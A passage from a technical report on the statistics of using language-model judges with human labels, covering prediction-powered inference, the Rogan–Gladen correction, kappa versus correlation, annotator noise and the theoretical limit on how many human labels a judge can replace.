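If a paper reports only kappa, a reader can use κ² in place of ρ². For pass/fail verdicts this never overstates the gain, and it is exact when the two pass rates match. The verbal labels that researchers often attach to kappa sound more impressive than the gains they correspond to:

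| Kappa | Usual description starting at this value | κ² | Maximum gain if pass rates match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Moderate agreement | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.61 | Substantial agreement | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0.81 | Almost perfect agreement | 0.66 | 2.9 |

Arawjo's simulations gave similar conversions. Kappa was about 0.6 when ρ² was 0.4, and about 0.43 when ρ² was 0.2.

The agreement rate r and the two pass rates are also enough to compute ρ, because the pass rates determine p_e. The covariance is (r − p_e)/2, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives ρ.

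Sahu and Demirtas consider it a disadvantage that kappa can be low when agreement is high. They cite an example from McHugh (2012), in which a human and an automated rater agreed 94.2% of the time but kappa was only 0.555. But the low kappa is more useful for predicting the gain. It implies a ρ² of at least 0.31 and a maximum gain of at least 1.45, whereas 94.2% agreement alone is compatible with no gain.

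### Graded scores and probabilities

Many judges give scores on a scale instead of verdicts. Adding a constant to the scores or changing their units doesn't affect the gain (see the previous section). A constant doesn't change how the scores vary around their mean, and a positive multiplier scales the covariance and the judge's standard deviation by the same factor, so ρ stays the same. *smartcor* (2026) proves the same for two-valued variables, whatever numbers stand for pass and fail.

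Kappa does not have this property. For graded scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by its squared size. With the means taken over the same items, it works out to:

weighted κ = 2 × Cov(y, f) / (Var(y) + Var(f) + (difference in means)²)

Weighted kappa equals ρ only when the judge and human scores have the same mean and variance, or when ρ is zero. For the judge that scores every essay one point too high, weighted kappa is 2/3 if the human scores have a variance of 1, even though ρ is 1 and PPI++ can correct the scores perfectly. The square of weighted kappa is therefore also a cautious substitute for ρ².

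Stretching some parts of the scale more than others affects the Pearson correlation. Suppose human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, and the judge always gives the corresponding outputs 60, 90, 95, 98 and 100 out of 100. The judge ranks every output correctly, but ρ² is only 0.72 because its scores bunch together at the top. PPI++ applied to these raw scores has a maximum gain of 3.5.

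The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between ranks, and in this example it is 1. Using it in the formula for an average score would badly overstate the gain. Arawjo recommends Pearson for averages and t-tests, and Spearman for tests that use only ranks, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank and Mann–Whitney tests. Even for rank tests, the gain is smaller than the Spearman correlation predicts when the real difference between groups is large. For pass/fail verdicts, the choice doesn't matter because the two correlations are identical.

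Recalibration can fix an uneven scale by replacing each judge score with the average human label among outputs that received that score. In the example, this turns 60 back into 1 and 90 back into 2, which raises ρ to 1. Dorner and colleagues show that recalibration with the true averages never lowers ρ², but evaluators have to estimate those averages from human labels. Recalibration can't raise ρ² for a pass/fail judge, because any change to two values only shifts and rescales them.

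A judge's probability that an output is good can be more informative than its verdict. Suppose a judge gives the following probabilities, and that they are accurate, so that humans pass 95% of the outputs to which it assigns 0.95:

| Judge's probability of a pass | Share of outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35% | Pass |
| 0.60 | 15% | Pass |
| 0.40 | 15% | Fail |
| 0.05 | 35% | Fail |

The verdicts agree with humans 84.5% of the time, and their ρ² is 0.48. A probability of 0.60 and one of 0.95 produce the same verdict. Using the probabilities themselves as scores raises ρ² to 0.58 and the maximum gain from 1.9 to 2.4, without extra human labels or judge calls.

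Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. They used the probability that the judge assigned to the evaluated model's answer, rather than whether the judge chose the same answer. This consistently increased the gain. The gain rose slightly above 2 when the evaluated model was Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for models whose accuracy was close to or above the judge's, in line with a theoretical limit that the next section explains.

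### Correlation across items, not across systems

Papers on automatic metrics often report a system-level correlation. Researchers average the human scores and the metric scores for each system, then correlate these averages across systems. A high value means the metric ranks systems in roughly the right order, but it gives little information about how many human labels the metric can replace when someone evaluates one of those systems.

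The gain depends on the random error in a judge's scores, but averaging over many items removes most of that error. If the team's judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, its expected pass rate would be 0.3 + 0.6 × the true pass rate. With enough outputs, its system-level correlation would approach 1, although its item-level correlation at a 60% pass rate is 0.62. The system-level correlation would also approach 1 for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, even though at a 50% pass rate its item-level ρ² is 0.01 and its maximum gain is 1.01.

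BLEU, a machine translation metric, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human scores for translation into English was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments. A correlation below 0.5 limits the gain to less than 1.33. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty and colleagues found an item-level correlation of 0.31 for ROUGE, a similar word-overlap metric, on answers to search questions.

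A system-level correlation can also depend heavily on which systems researchers include. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgments using only pairs of summarization systems with similar automatic scores, which are the comparisons researchers usually care about. Its best estimate was close to zero.

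Pooling items from several systems causes a subtler error because it can inflate the correlation. Suppose humans pass 90% of system A's outputs and 10% of system B's. A judge recognizes which system wrote each output and passes 90% of A's and 10% of B's at random. Its correlation with human labels is zero within each system. Pooling equal numbers of outputs from both systems raises the correlation to 0.64, which would suggest a maximum gain of 1.7, even though the judge gives no gain within either system.

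The term "sample-level correlation" can also mislead. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) follows a common definition, which correlates scores across systems separately for each item and then averages the results. That measures whether a metric can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. The ρ in the formula for n_eff instead correlates scores across many items from the one system under evaluation.

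### Comparing two systems

If two systems, A and B, answer separate random samples of questions, each has its own estimate and its own correlation. Chen and colleagues add the two variances:

variance of the difference = (Var(y_A)/n_A) × (1 − ρ_A² × N_A/(n_A + N_A)) + (Var(y_B)/n_B) × (1 − ρ_B² × N_B/(n_B + N_B))

Evaluators more often give both systems the same questions. The correlation that counts is then the one between the human differences, D, and the judge differences, G, as the previous section explained. If n questions have human labels for both systems and N more have only judge scores, the variance is:

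variance of the difference = (Var(D)/n) × (1 − Corr(D, G)² × N/(n + N))

Pairing usually helps even without a judge. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that similar models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so much of the variation cancels when evaluators subtract one model's score from the other's. But the subtraction also removes much of the variation that the judge could predict.

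Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out the effect for two versions of the same AI agent. Let r_y be the correlation between the two versions' true results across questions, and r_e the correlation between the judge's errors on them, after allowing for its average error rates. With many unlabelled questions:

paired gain − 1 = (single-system gain − 1) × (1 − r_y)/(1 − r_e)

The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, that each verdict depends only on whether the version being judged succeeded, and that the two versions have equal variances.

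Suppose both versions pass 50% of questions and have the same true result on 90% of them, so r_y is 0.8. Suppose also that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. On each version alone, ρ is then 0.8 and the maximum gain is 2.8.

If the judge's errors on the two versions are independent, r_e is zero. The versions truly differ on 100 of 1,000 questions. The judge reports a difference on 82 of those, but also on 162 of the 900 where there is none. Corr(D, G) is only 0.51, and the maximum gain falls to 1.36.

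Suppose the judge always gives both versions the same verdict when their true results are the same, even if that verdict is wrong, but its errors remain independent on the 100 questions where those results differ. Then r_e is 0.9, the 162 false differences disappear, Corr(D, G) rises to 0.88, and the maximum gain rises to 4.6. Errors might coincide when the outputs are nearly identical, or when a question is hard to judge whichever version answered it.

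| Design | Gain from the judge | Variance of the difference × n |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, human labels only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Separate questions, with judge | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| Same questions, human labels only | 1 | 0.10 |
| Same questions, with judge, independent errors | 1.36 | 0.074 |
| Same questions, with judge, mostly shared errors | 4.6 | 0.022 |

Here n is the number of human labels per version, and the judge scores are unlimited. The table also shows why evaluators shouldn't choose a design by its gain. The judge multiplies the effective sample size by 2.8 when the versions answer separate questions, but human labels alone still give a more precise comparison when the versions answer the same questions.

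Real judges often break the assumption of equal error rates. Li compared three judges on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using automated tests as the reference instead of human labels. In 32 of the 60 judge–pair combinations, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions in a way that affected the comparison. An evaluator should therefore calculate Corr(D, G) directly from questions with reference labels for both versions, rather than infer it from the judge's accuracy on one of them. When Li tested the paired correction with 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, which is a gain of about 1.1, or roughly nine extra labelled tasks.

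## The upper limit on the gain, and which corrections reach it

Tuned PPI's maximum gain is 1/(1 − ρ²), and for pass/fail verdicts no unbiased correction does better. A better judge raises this limit, but Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Judge scores can then at most double the value of the human labels.

### Why no unbiased correction beats tuned PPI

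With pass/fail data, the true pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are all unknown. A calibration item provides information about each of them, but an item with only a judge score provides information only about the judge's overall pass rate, which depends on all three. A million such items would determine that rate almost exactly, but would not show how much of it comes from false passes.

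The Cramér–Rao bound uses the information in a dataset to set a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Dorner and colleagues added up the information from n calibration items and N judge-only items to calculate this limit for the pass rate, and it exactly equals the variance of PPI with the best weight. Chaganty and colleagues had proved in 2018 that their version of the method was optimal in the worst case. The newer proof covers every pass rate and every pass/fail judge.

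The proof assumes that humans label a random sample and that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance. It also treats each item as a pair of verdicts and ignores the prompt. An estimator that uses extra information or allows some bias can do better.

### Rogan–Gladen and PPI differ only in the weight

Epidemiologists have long corrected disease counts for the errors of a screening test. The standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, inverts the formula for the judge's expected pass rate:

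Rogan–Gladen estimate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges. The team's judge passed 67% of the 4,800 unlabelled outputs, so the corrected estimate is (0.67 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 61.7%.

This looks quite different from PPI, but the two are closely related. On the calibration set, the judge's pass rate equals 1 − specificity plus J times the human pass rate, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Substituting this into the formula gives:

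Rogan–Gladen estimate = average human label + (1/J) × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the calibration set)

This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J. In the running example, the methods therefore compare as follows:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Standard error | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 60.0% | 3.46 points | 200 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.62 | 60.6% | 2.75 points | 317 |
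| Basic PPI | 1 | 61.0% | 3.05 points | 259 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 61.7% | 4.52 points | 117 |

The best weight is never above 1. Basic PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1 for any judge better than chance, so Rogan–Gladen overshoots the best weight by at least as much as basic PPI does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen also has higher variance than basic PPI unless the judge is perfect.

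In the table, the effective sample sizes for human labels only and for Rogan–Gladen add up to the one for tuned PPI: 200 + 117 = 317. This is no coincidence. A calibration set shows how often humans passed the outputs, and also how often the judge was wrong on good and bad ones. The human-only estimate uses just the pass rate, Rogan–Gladen in effect uses just the error rates, and tuned PPI combines the two in the best proportion. The gain from Rogan–Gladen is therefore always the tuned gain minus 1:

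Rogan–Gladen gain = ρ² / (1 − ρ² + 1/k)

With unlimited judge scores, it beats the human labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition from the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854, and even then the method helps only at some pass rates:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Pass rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
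|---|---|
| 0.80 | None |
| 0.86 | 37% to 63% |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which humans labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of basic PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

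The same paper tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. It covered three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with a rival model, with 414 to 494 votes each, and used a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 0.27 to 0.30 |
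| Basic PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide covers most of the possible range, so it is almost useless. The comparison of estimators had no human-only baseline, but by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give 90% intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The tuned intervals were much better than the alternatives but slightly wider than these human-only intervals, so they provide no evidence that the judges saved any human labels.

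### When Rogan–Gladen is the better choice

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that the calibration set can have a different pass rate from the outputs under evaluation. Suppose the team reuses its 200 labels to evaluate a new model with a true pass rate of 80%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will pass 78% of the new model's outputs. Basic PPI subtracts the old bias of 6 points and gives 72%. Tuned PPI is further off, at about 67%, because it gives more weight to the old human labels. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 80%.

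Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They fixed the true pass rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's pass rate from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

This also lets a team choose how many good and bad outputs to include in the calibration set, for example by drawing them from an archive of labelled data. Lee and colleagues give a rule for using a small pilot sample to choose the mix. For the team's judge, the best mix is close to half and half, but switching to it from 120 good and 80 bad outputs would reduce the variance by only about 4%.

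The advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both models. This strong assumption often failed in Li's comparison of coding-agent versions. If the team can label a fresh random sample of the new model's outputs, it doesn't need the assumption, and tuned PPI is the better method.

### Replacing each score with the expected human label

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also derives an estimator with the lowest possible large-sample variance for any kind of score. The estimator recalibrates the judge's scores to the expected human label, as in the previous section, and then applies the PPI correction.

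For the team's judge, the result is 60.6%, the same as for tuned PPI. The two methods always agree in large samples for pass/fail verdicts, because these have only two possible values and a straight line can pass through any two points. Maximum likelihood, which finds the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most probable, has the same large-sample variance.

With more than two score levels, the expected human label may not be linear in the judge's score, and tuned PPI can then lose a lot of information. In the paper's simulation, a judge gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The average human scores at those levels were 1, 2 and a third value that ranged from 3 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. When the third average was 3, all the corrections gave equally wide intervals. As it rose, the estimator that used a separate average for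 each level gave narrower intervals than the others.

The maximum gains follow from the simulation's settings. When the third average is 9:

| Method | Maximum gain |
|---|---|
| Basic PPI | 1.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 4.6 |
| Expected human label for each score | 13.7 |

Real rating scales are probably less uneven than this, but if a judge scores on a scale, it is still worth plotting the average human label at each score before fitting a straight line.

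### A judge no better than the model it grades

The limit of two applies when the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. Dorner and colleagues use this condition to describe evaluation at the frontier, where a new model may be better than any available judge. On a task with two possible answers, a judge can grade the model by answering the question itself and comparing answers. The agreement rate is then the judge's accuracy and the pass rate is the model's, so the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the model.

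The condition means that the judge agrees with humans no more often than a judge that passes everything. If a model passes 90% of the time, passing everything gives 90% agreement, so the limit applies to any judge with agreement of 90% or less. Swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" doesn't change ρ², so the same limit holds for hard tests. If a model passes only 20% of the time, a judge that fails everything has 80% agreement, and the gain is at most 2 for any judge with agreement between 50% and 80%.

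To prove the limit, Dorner and colleagues hold the pass rate b and the agreement rate fixed. The only thing left to vary is how the judge's errors divide between false passes and false fails. As this changes, ρ² is highest at one of the two extremes:

- If the judge passes every bad output, ρ² is at most 1/9 and the gain at most 1.125.
- If the judge passes no bad outputs, all its errors are false fails. Above an agreement rate of two-thirds, ρ² is then highest when the agreement rate equals the pass rate. It is (2b − 1)/(2b), which gives a gain of 2b. At lower agreement rates, ρ² is at most 1/4.

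Since b is below 1, the gain gets close to 2 only for models that pass almost every time.

Take 1,000 outputs from a model with a pass rate of 90%, and a judge that agrees with humans on 90% of them. There are 100 bad outputs, and the judge makes 100 errors:

| False fails | False passes | ρ² | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
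| 10 | 90 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the judge fails 200 outputs, including all 100 bad ones. Half of the outputs it fails are good, but its verdicts still narrow the search for failures considerably. In the last row, the judge passes everything, so its verdicts don't help find failures.

The gain can be much smaller if the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the model is right on every question that the judge gets right, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and marks the model correct. The judge's specificity is therefore zero, and the gain can't exceed 1.125. If the judge is 80% accurate and the model is 90% accurate, the gain is only 1.01. The judge would also rank models of this kind in reverse order of accuracy, because a better model disagrees with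 it more often.

The limit extends to judges that give probabilities. Dorner and colleagues first recalibrate the judge, then replace the agreement rate with the soft agreement, the average probability that the judge assigns to the correct verdict. For a recalibrated score:

ρ² = 1 − (1 − soft agreement) / (2b(1 − b))

If the soft agreement is no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), which is below 0.5. This result covers only tuned PPI, because proving it for every unbiased estimator is much harder when scores can take any value.

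### Experiments with judges from 2024 and later

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using judges from 2024. They measured the correlation between judge and reference verdicts and calculated the largest possible gain with unlimited judge scores.

The MMLU experiments used models from the HELM leaderboard and treated the judge's own answers as the answer key. The gain was above 2 only when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which was weaker than GPT-4, so the theoretical limit did not strictly apply. In many cases the gain was well below 2.

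On MT-Bench, experts compared answers from six models in pairs, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The gain came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the experiment, Palmyra-X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

The MMLU and TruthfulQA experiments are a rather harsh test of judging because the judge had to answer each question itself, which made judging as hard as the task. Most judges read the answer they are grading, and some also see a reference solution. Only the MT-Bench experiment had a judge that read the answers, and it had just one judge.

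Lee and colleagues found similar results with more recent judges. They estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Alpaca-13B with other models. None met the condition for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. That condition is equivalent to a ρ² of at least 0.5, so tuned PPI would have had a gain below 2 with all seven. The stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to meeting it.

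The results in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* are weaker still. Its estimates of sensitivity and specificity for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 imply maximum gains between 1.02 and 1.28. GPT-5.2 had the highest gain when judging Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of the lowest when judging Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 votes.

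These gains are low because the judges didn't predict individual users' votes very well. The limit of two doesn't explain them, because GPT-5.2's agreement rate was well above Claude Opus 4's win rate. Claude Opus 4 won about half of its comparisons, and GPT-5.2 agreed with users on about 73% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The task can matter more than the judge. Lee and colleagues found that even GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human preferences. Its ρ² was therefore at least 0.5, so tuned PPI could at least double the effective sample size.

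### Judges that make fewer errors than the model

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader, or when the evaluated model is weak. In all three cases, the judge makes fewer errors than the model. If it makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, and both the pass rate and the agreement rate are at least 0.5, they prove that:

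maximum gain ≤ 2/ε

A judge with half the model's error rate therefore has a gain of at most 4. For pass/fail verdicts, the true maximum is lower. The gain is again highest when all the judge's errors are false fails, and the formula for ρ² then gives a gain of b × (1 + 1/ε), which is below 3 at ε = 0.5.

The team's own judge is wrong on 18% of outputs and the model fails on 40%, so ε is 0.45. The general bound on the gain is 4.4 and the best case is 1.9, but this judge's maximum gain is 1.63 because most of its errors are false passes.

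How long an advantage lasts depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a specialised grader is wrong on only 2% of outputs, whichever model it grades:

| Model's pass rate | ε | General bound, 2/ε | Best case for pass/fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 20 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

This grader works very well for a model that fails one time in five, but for a model that fails one time in 50, it can at most double the effective number of human labels. To keep the same gain, its error rate would have to fall in proportion to the model's failure rate. Easier judging is therefore a good way to address the limit on hard tasks, where models still fail often, but it helps less on tasks that models have nearly mastered.

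The argument from weak models is sound, but the experiments suggest that the judge must be much stronger than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can help to evaluate the small, cheap models that developers use in many products. A judge that is weaker overall may also be stronger on some topics, but this rarely helped on MMLU. Even when Claude judged GPT-4, a slightly weaker model, the gain was above 2 in only 6 of the 57 subjects.

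### If the judge's error rates were known

The limit on the gain exists because the team has to estimate the judge's error rates from the calibration set. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out what would happen if it already knew them exactly:

gain = 1 + kρ²

If every extra judge score were worth ρ² of a human label, the gain would have no upper limit. The team's 4,800 judge scores would be worth about 1,850 labels, and n_eff would be about 2,050 instead of 317.

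In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly, and a wrong value causes a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose the team assumes a specificity of 0.75 when the true value is 0.70. Its estimate will be about 3 points too high, with a standard error of only about 1.1 points. The total error is then larger than that of tuned PPI, which has no bias and a standard error of 2.75 points. An error of 0.05 in the specificity is quite likely, because the calibration set has only 80 bad outputs, which gives the specificity a standard error of about 0.05.

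When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is a wrong value for the share of good outputs that the judge fails. Shen and colleagues also show that values that are slightly wrong can still reduce the total error in a small sample, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. As the sample grows, the variance shrinks but the bias remains, and the ordinary estimate eventually becomes more accurate.

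The practical method therefore uses a range for each error rate instead of an exact value. It calculates the ranges as 75% credible intervals from the calibration set, then finds the maximum likelihood estimate with the error rates restricted to those intervals. This introduces a small bias, so the proof that tuned PPI is optimal doesn't apply.

The improvement was modest. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B judged a small Qwen model's classifications of toxic comments, and in another, Llama 3.3 70B judged the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers. In both, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned PPI, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that grouped the items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and just over 30% on the safety data, with the largest reductions when there were few human labels.

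The intervals come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no outside information about the judge. The theory also doesn't cover this double use of the data. Getting close to a gain of 1 + kρ² would require reliable evidence about the judge's error rates from elsewhere, such as a large labelled dataset on which the judge behaves in the same way. Shen and colleagues leave that to future work.

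## Noise in the human labels, and panels of several judges

Two human graders often disagree about the same output, although this report has so far treated each human label as the truth. No judge can predict the part of a label that depends on who gave it, so this noise limits the gain from even a perfect judge. Combining several judges can raise the correlation with human labels, but only as far as the judges make different mistakes.

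### The gain when human labels are noisy

If a very large number of graders labelled every output, each output would have an average human verdict, such as 0.8 if 80% of graders passed it. Single labels vary because outputs differ in their average verdict and because individual graders depart from that average.

Chaganty and colleagues, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, define γ as the second variance (annotator noise) divided by the first (true variance between items). With many unlabelled items, they show that:

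gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ_avg² + γ)

Here ρ_avg is the judge's correlation with the average human verdict. The numerator is the variance of a single label divided by the true variance between items. A judge can remove at most a fraction ρ_avg² of the true variance, and none of the noise γ.

Without noise, the gain is the usual 1/(1 − ρ²). Noise limits the gain from even a perfect judge to (1 + γ)/γ. For example, when half of the variance in the labels is noise (γ = 1), a perfect judge gives a gain of only 2.

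A team can estimate γ by having two graders label some of the same outputs independently, because the expected correlation between their labels is 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 1, this correlation is 0.5, so using a second human as the judge would give a gain of at most 1.33. A perfect judge does better because it predicts the average verdict without adding noise of its own.

### Counting the noise only once

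The ρ in the rest of this report is the correlation with single human labels, which is lower than ρ_avg because the labels contain noise. Noise leaves the covariance with the judge unchanged but multiplies the variance of the labels by 1 + γ, so:

ρ² = ρ_avg² / (1 + γ)

Substituting this into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives the formula with γ, so a team that measures ρ on its own calibration set has already allowed for the noise.

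The team's judge has a ρ² of 0.385 against single labels. If γ is 0.5, then ρ_avg² is 0.385 × 1.5, or 0.58, and both formulas give a maximum gain of 1.63. If the team mistakenly used 0.385 as ρ_avg² in the formula with γ, it would count the noise twice and get 1.35.

The opposite mistake is to measure the correlation against the average of many graders and then collect single labels for the evaluation. Setting ρ² = 0.58 in 1/(1 − ρ²) gives a gain of about 2.4, which is more than the team would get with single labels.

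### The 2018 experiment

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers rated machine-written news summaries on a three-point scale, edited them to improve their quality, and checked whether systems had answered search questions correctly. The noise was large for most of these tasks:

| What workers judged | γ | Correlation between two workers | Maximum gain, perfect metric |
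|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Lack of redundancy | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Overall quality | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Amount of editing needed | 0.36 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| Answer correct according to any source paragraph | 0.95 | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| Average correctness across source paragraphs | 0.91 | 0.52 | 2.1 |

The last two columns follow from γ. The automatic metrics, which included BLEU and ROUGE, typically gave gains of 1.08 to 1.15.

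The experiment also produced estimates of the gain with one of the two problems removed. The gain would be 1.42 to 1.69 with noiseless human labels and 2.38 to 7.25 with a perfect metric. Both ranges look too high. At γ = 1, a gain of 1.15 implies a ρ_avg² of 0.26, and such a metric would give a gain of only 1.35 over noiseless labels. The reported estimates probably compare a metric combined with noiseless labels to ordinary noisy labels, so they include the benefit of better labels.

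The researchers used the average of each item's two or three worker labels as the perfect metric. That average includes the label it is supposed to predict, which probably explains how the gain reached 7.25 when the highest limit in the table is 3.8.

Asking annotators to edit summaries instead of giving overall ratings reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36. With the same metric, this raised the gain for one summarization system from 1.06 to 1.15. But an edit cost about $0.40 per summary and a rating about $0.15, so $60 buys 150 edits or 400 ratings. For that money, ratings give the more precise estimate despite their lower gain. The variance of the tuned estimate, relative to the true variance between summaries, is about 0.0047 with ratings and 0.0079 with edits.

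Asking for edits also changes what is being measured, since a summary that needs few corrections is not necessarily one that readers like. Chaganty and colleagues warn that evaluators still have to choose a question that captures what they want to measure. They also found ways to improve labels without changing the question. Ratings were less noisy when workers also had to edit the summary, and when the scale had three levels instead of five. For the search questions, asking workers to highlight the text that supported their decision improved quality at no extra cost.

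### One label per item or several

Averaging several labels for each output also reduces noise, but on a fixed budget it usually makes the estimate worse.

Suppose a team can afford B labels and puts t of them on each item, so that it labels B/t items. Averaging t labels divides the annotator variance by t, but having fewer items multiplies the variance of the mean by t. With unlimited judge scores:

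variance = (t × true variance × (1 − ρ_avg²) + annotator variance) / B

The noise term doesn't depend on t, because the total number of labels is fixed, but the other term grows with t. One label per item is therefore best, with or without a judge. The only exception is when the judge predicts the average verdict perfectly, in which case t makes no difference.

The next table is for a budget of 600 labels, with γ = 1 and ρ_avg² = 0.6. The last two columns show how many singly labelled items would be needed for the same precision without a judge.

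| Labels per item | Items labelled | Maximum gain from the judge | Worth without the judge | Worth with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.43 | 600 | 857 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.82 | 300 | 545 |
| 5 | 120 | 2.00 | 200 | 400 |

Repeated labelling makes the judge look better, raising its gain from 1.43 to 2.00, but it cuts the effective sample size of the final estimate by more than half. A high gain against averaged labels may therefore reflect poor use of the human labelling budget.

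Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing the better of two pass/fail classifiers. Taking a majority vote among three labels makes each item's label more reliable, which multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers by at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many items multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or about 1.73. Their full proof covers large budgets, and they searched nearly five billion smaller cases without finding an exception.

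The rule has limits, though. If each new item has a substantial cost of its own, more labels per item can be worthwhile. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives:

best t = √((cost per item / cost per label) × γ / (1 − ρ_avg²))

With the table's values, if an item costs four times as much as a label, the best t is about 3, compared with 2 without a judge. In the running example, the 5,000 outputs already exist, so a new item costs almost nothing beyond its label.

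The average of single labels estimates how often a random grader would pass a random output, which can differ from the share of outputs that most graders would pass. If 60% of graders would pass each output, the first figure is 60% and the second is 100%, and collecting more single labels would not remove the difference. For this reason, Dorner and Hardt make an exception when an accurate error rate matters more than a ranking. Their theorem can also fail when label errors favour the worse classifier.

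Evaluators sometimes want to know how divided the graders are, and a single label per item can't show this. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes two comments that have the same most common label, though raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one than on the other. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best way to split a budget between items and ratings per item depended on the metric used to compare two models. More ratings per item were better for mean absolute error, while more items were better for a metric called Wins. Even with 1,000 items, a comparison using mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance.

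Finally, the formulas assume that each label comes from an independently chosen grader, but most teams have a few graders who each label many outputs. Suppose three graders each label a third of the calibration set, and graders' pass rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 points because some are stricter than others. This adds a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, which is slightly larger than the team's standard error of 2.75 points with tuned PPI. Neither labelling more outputs with the same three people nor using a better judge would reduce it.

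*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied this problem in significance tests. For mean absolute error on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

### Why panels of judges reach a limit

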